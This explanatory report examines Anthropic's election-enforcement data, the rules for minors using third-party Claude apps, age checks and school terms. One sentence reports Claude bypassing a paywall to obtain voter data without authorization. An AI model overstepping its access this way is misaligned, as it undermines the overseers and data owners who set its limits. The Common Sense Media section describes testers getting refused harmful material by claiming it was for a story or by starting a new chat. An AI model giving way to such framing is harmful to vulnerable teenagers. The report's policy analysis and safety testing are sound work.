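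Other researchers have studied accuracy. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported on 151,872 answers from Claude and six other AI products to common questions from voters in 63 closely fought races. The answers included wrong and outdated information about voting and candidates. Accuracy varied a good deal between products, with significant gaps between English and Spanish answers.

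Errors like these can mislead a voter as badly as a user's deliberate falsehood, but they never appear in Anthropic's enforcement figures, because the Usage Policy governs users. The figures also exclude anything Claude does on its own. For example, *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, 2026) reported that Claude had obtained the state's aggregate vote counts without permission during a training run, though it didn't access voter registration records.

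All of these outside tests date from 2026, after Anthropic had lifted its general ban on campaigning, so they can't show whether Claude wrote campaign material while the ban was in force. The best evidence on that is Anthropic's statement that campaigning was the main violation in its 2024 sample. That statement doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic may have counted conversations as violations even when Claude refused the request.

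Outsiders could check more if they had better data. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, praised Anthropic for creating Clio and suggested that regulators look at how to keep such tools running and share them with trusted researchers. It noted that Meta had given researchers a similar tool, CrowdTangle, and then shut it down.

Anthropic has since acknowledged, in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), that a handful of AI companies hold most of the data on real use, and that the analyses they publish often answer the companies' own questions. It had run a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic collected aggregate data for the groups, and they analyzed it themselves. A study like that could estimate how often people ask for prohibited election material. To find out what happened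 to those people afterwards, the researchers would also need Anthropic's records of warnings and bans.

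## Access for minors through other companies' apps

In June 2024, Anthropic began allowing minors to use third-party apps built on Claude, under separate guidelines, while keeping its own apps for adults. It leaves most of the details to each organisation. It promises to audit apps already running but describes no approval process before launch. Most of the public evidence about minors and Claude comes from Claude.ai, which minors aren't supposed to use.

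Anthropic's different rules for its own apps and other companies' apps have odd results. A 17-year-old can't have a Claude.ai account, even with a parent's permission, but a seven-year-old can talk to Claude through a third-party app, because the guidelines have no minimum age. Under Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025, a parent can't lend a child an account either, because users may not make their accounts available to anyone else.

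Anthropic's stated reason, as quoted by Website Planet, was the benefit to younger users in "certain use cases". This best supports narrow products, such as a maths tutor that discusses only maths. But Anthropic didn't limit the permission to tutoring, and a company that makes a general chatbot for children has to follow the same guidelines as one that makes a spelling game.

### The safeguards

In the guidelines, Anthropic lists four technical measures that an organisation might take:

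- age verification, so that only the intended users can get in
- moderation and filtering of harmful or inappropriate content
- monitoring and reporting, to find problems and deal with them
- advice for minors on using the product safely and responsibly

These measures are only examples, because Anthropic thinks each organisation knows best how people will use its product. Anthropic sets no standard for any of them, so age verification could mean checking a passport or, arguably, asking a child to type in a date of birth.

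Anthropic may also supply a child-safety system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Claude receives along with the user's messages. Organisations should use it if Anthropic offers it, but Anthropic warns that such measures are "not infallible" and that organisations still need their own safeguards.

Organisations must also comply with child-safety and privacy laws, such as the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). COPPA applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to other services that know they are collecting personal data from children that young. These services must usually tell parents what data they collect and get a parent's consent first. Anthropic wants organisations to state their compliance publicly, such as on their websites, so that parents can at least see what a company has promised. COPPA doesn't protect teenagers, so the technical measures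 matter more for them.

Anthropic's guidelines also repeat the general requirement to tell users they are talking to an AI. The current Usage Policy requires chatbots to show this notice at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. The notice doesn't have to name Claude or Anthropic, so a parent may not be able to tell from the app which company's model their child is talking to.

### How binding the guidelines are

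Anthropic describes the same safeguards more strictly in some documents than in others. Its guidelines say organisations "should" adopt them, and later call them "recommendations". The Usage Policy, both in 2024 and now, says organisations "must" comply with the guidelines. A later help page, *Child safety guidance for developers*, refers to "the additional safeguards Anthropic requires", but in the next sentence calls them "a range of possible measures".

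The most natural reading that reconciles these texts is that an organisation must have real safeguards but can choose which ones. An app without age verification might comply if it had good filters and monitoring, but an app with no safeguards would break the policy.

Anthropic says it "will periodically audit" organisations. It doesn't say how often, what the auditors look at or whether it will publish the results. If an organisation has a high rate of violations and hasn't adopted the safeguards, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them. It may then suspend or close the account if the organisation doesn't, or if the violation rate stays high. Anthropic gives no figure for a high rate and no deadline for improvement.

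Under this procedure, an app with no safeguards and few detected violations wouldn't get a request. Anthropic could still act against it, because ignoring the guidelines breaches the Usage Policy. But the guidelines are probably a better indication than the policy of how Anthropic expects to use its powers.

A violation rate is also a crude measure of whether an app is good for children, because Claude can give a ten-year-old a wrong answer, or one written for an adult, without anyone breaking the Usage Policy.

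Anthropic may not have vetted a children's app that runs on Claude, though parents might assume it has. Common Sense Media wrote in its 2026 assessment that Anthropic's requirements for developers extend accountability to other companies' products "at least in principle". That is fair, but neither the guidelines nor the developer guidance mentions an inspection before launch. The Usage Policy also has no application program for companies that want to serve children, though it has them for companies in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

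Requiring approval before launch would slow down small developers, and an inspection would soon be out of date for an app that changes every month. But if Anthropic checks apps only after launch, children may already have been harmed by the time it notices a problem.

### A homework app for 12-year-olds

Suppose a small American company uses the API to build a homework helper for 12-year-olds. It accepts Anthropic's commercial terms. Because the pupils are under 13, the company also needs their parents' consent before it collects personal data. It posts a notice that the helper is an AI, states on its website that it complies with COPPA, and adds a basic content filter.

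The company also has to decide what the helper should do when a pupil asks for a finished essay. Common Sense Media found that Claude wrote full essays and completed homework on request on Claude.ai. The same model would probably do so in the app unless the company told it to give hints instead. The company can then launch without asking Anthropic.

Suppose the filter works badly, and some pupils ask for ways to starve themselves while others hand in essays that Claude wrote. Both groups are breaking the Usage Policy, which prohibits requesting methods of restricting food and submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution. Anthropic monitors API use, so it could detect the first violation fairly easily, but it would rarely detect the second because pupils hand in their essays elsewhere.

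If the violation rate is high, Anthropic may ask the company to add a better filter and monitoring. If the company refuses, Anthropic may suspend its account, and every pupil would lose the helper, including those who used it only for help with fractions. Anthropic may also suspend the account if the company complies but the violations continue. It hasn't committed to any of these steps, so it could instead give the company more time.

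The audits would matter more if the company had no filter but its pupils rarely asked for anything prohibited, because monitoring would then turn up little. Anthropic might learn about the missing filter only by examining the app.

### What Anthropic has published about compliance

Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) is mainly about child sexual abuse material and contains no results from audits of apps that serve minors. Anthropic published it a year after signing principles for preventing child sexual abuse from the child-safety organisation Thorn. Between April 15, 2024 and March 31, 2025, Anthropic reported 859 images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit. It found them by comparing users' uploads with known abuse images.

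That figure covers only Anthropic's own services, and the people who uploaded the images may all have been adults. For third-party services, Anthropic wrote that its partners maintain their own screening systems. It didn't say how many children's apps it had audited, how many lacked safeguards or whether it had suspended any.

It can also be hard to tell which children's products run on Claude. Anthropic's July 2026 announcement, *Claude for Teachers*, lists nine education tools that teachers can connect to Claude, including MagicSchool, Brisk Teaching and Eedi. These connections let a teacher use another company's tool from within Claude, but they don't show that the company's own products for pupils run on Claude.

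### Keeping minors off Claude.ai

Anthropic has done more, at least in public, to keep minors out of its own apps. In December 2025 it announced that it would begin flagging users who seemed to be under 18 and deactivating their accounts, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

Common Sense Media tested Claude.ai from January to February 25, 2026. Its testers posed as teenagers aged 13 to 17 who had lied about their age to open an account. In March it rated Claude a "moderate" risk overall. When testers mentioned self-harm, Claude firmly directed them to real-world help and offered a way to call or text 988, the US crisis line. Claude also made clear that it wasn't a friend or a substitute for human relationships.

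This protection often disappeared when a tester opened a new chat. Claude then gave detailed information about harmful substances that it had refused to give earlier, when the same tester had shown signs of suicidal thoughts. Testers could also get refused material by saying it was for a story. Common Sense Media advised teenagers not to use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support.

Claude sometimes asked testers their age, with no clear pattern, and kept talking to them even when there was substantial evidence that they were teenagers. The reviewers thought it should have refused or ended the chat. Anthropic had announced the removal of underage users only weeks before, which makes this a poor result. The detection system may not have been fully in use yet, or may have missed the testers.

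Common Sense Media didn't test third-party apps, so these results don't transfer directly to them. Those apps may use the same models, but each company chooses its own filters, instructions and memory settings. The crisis panel is a feature of Claude.ai, so another company would probably have to build its own. A tutoring app that discusses only fractions could well be safer for a child than Claude.ai, while a poorly supervised chatbot could be less safe.

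Anthropic has since added stronger age checks. *Age assurance on Claude*, dated May 18, 2026, says that Anthropic disables accounts that show signs of belonging to a minor. The owner can get the account back by proving their age to Yoti, an outside verification company, with a selfie, an identity document or Yoti's app. Yoti tells Anthropic only whether the person passed, and deletes the images and documents after the check.

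Anthropic also uses age information from app stores. Some US states now require the stores to verify users' ages and share the result with app developers, according to Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. If the store has identified someone as under 18, that person can't create a Claude account or sign in to one through the mobile app. This works even if a child reveals nothing about their age in conversation, but it applies only to the mobile app, and Anthropic is introducing it state by state. A child using a laptop can still claim to be an adult and use Claude unless Anthropic notices.

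On July 8, 2026, Anthropic's new privacy policy took effect, allowing the company to ask consumers to verify their age or identity "in certain circumstances". Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* noted that Anthropic hadn't explained those circumstances. Techzine suspected that the company wanted to check identities to restore access to its newest models, which the US government had blocked for foreign users. Gizmodo was sceptical because the age checks had been planned for months and a driver's licence usually doesn't prove citizenship. An Anthropic engineer denied any connection and said the update would affect only a small subset of users.

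The timing supports Gizmodo's account of the age checks. But the clause also covers identity, and keeping out minors doesn't explain why Anthropic would need to know who an adult is. Gizmodo also reported public unease about Persona, the company Anthropic had chosen in April to check identity documents and selfies. Earlier that year, researchers had found that Persona compared people's biometric data with government watchlists.

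The July changes do not apply to the homework app. According to Anthropic's *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2026), they cover only its Free, Pro and Max consumer accounts and exclude its developer platform. The company that runs a third-party app is still responsible for checking its users' ages. A teenager who loses a Claude.ai account could therefore move to a third-party app with weaker checks.

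### School terms for teachers, not pupils

Anthropic entered American schools in July 2026 but didn't open Claude to pupils. Claude for Teachers is free for verified teachers and other school staff, and Anthropic describes it as "for educators only". Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, which cover kindergarten through high school, allow a school to make Claude available only to its own employees. Anthropic says it doesn't collect data directly from students.

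Teachers may still enter pupils' information into Claude. The terms mention grades, test results, discipline records and special education data. Anthropic may not train models on this information or use it for targeted advertising.

The terms also cover API keys, but the limit to employees seems to rule out using one to build a chatbot for pupils. A school that wanted such a chatbot would presumably have to accept Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms and follow the guidelines for minors, or buy a third-party app.

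Critics of the launch worried mainly about student data. In *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned*, Langreo (2026) quoted Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's public schools, who welcomed the competition but objected that Anthropic had bypassed the district officials who vet such tools. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, said that a technology company can't simply declare that it complies with FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of education records. The law applies to school districts, and teachers can very rarely consent to sharing student data.

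Anthropic told Langreo that teachers should always follow district policies and that it was working on a version for districts. On August 28, it launched that version and changed the examples of analysing student data in its July announcement to refer to data with the students' identities removed. On a help page also called *Claude for Teachers*, it now tells individual teachers to leave out identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorised them to decide on its use.

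These changes address much of the criticism about data, but only part of Racine's, because individual teachers can still sign up without their district. Districts that accept the school terms can audit how Anthropic handles their data, normally once a year. The guidelines for minors don't give schools or parents a similar right to audit a third-party app, although a school could negotiate one with the company that makes it.
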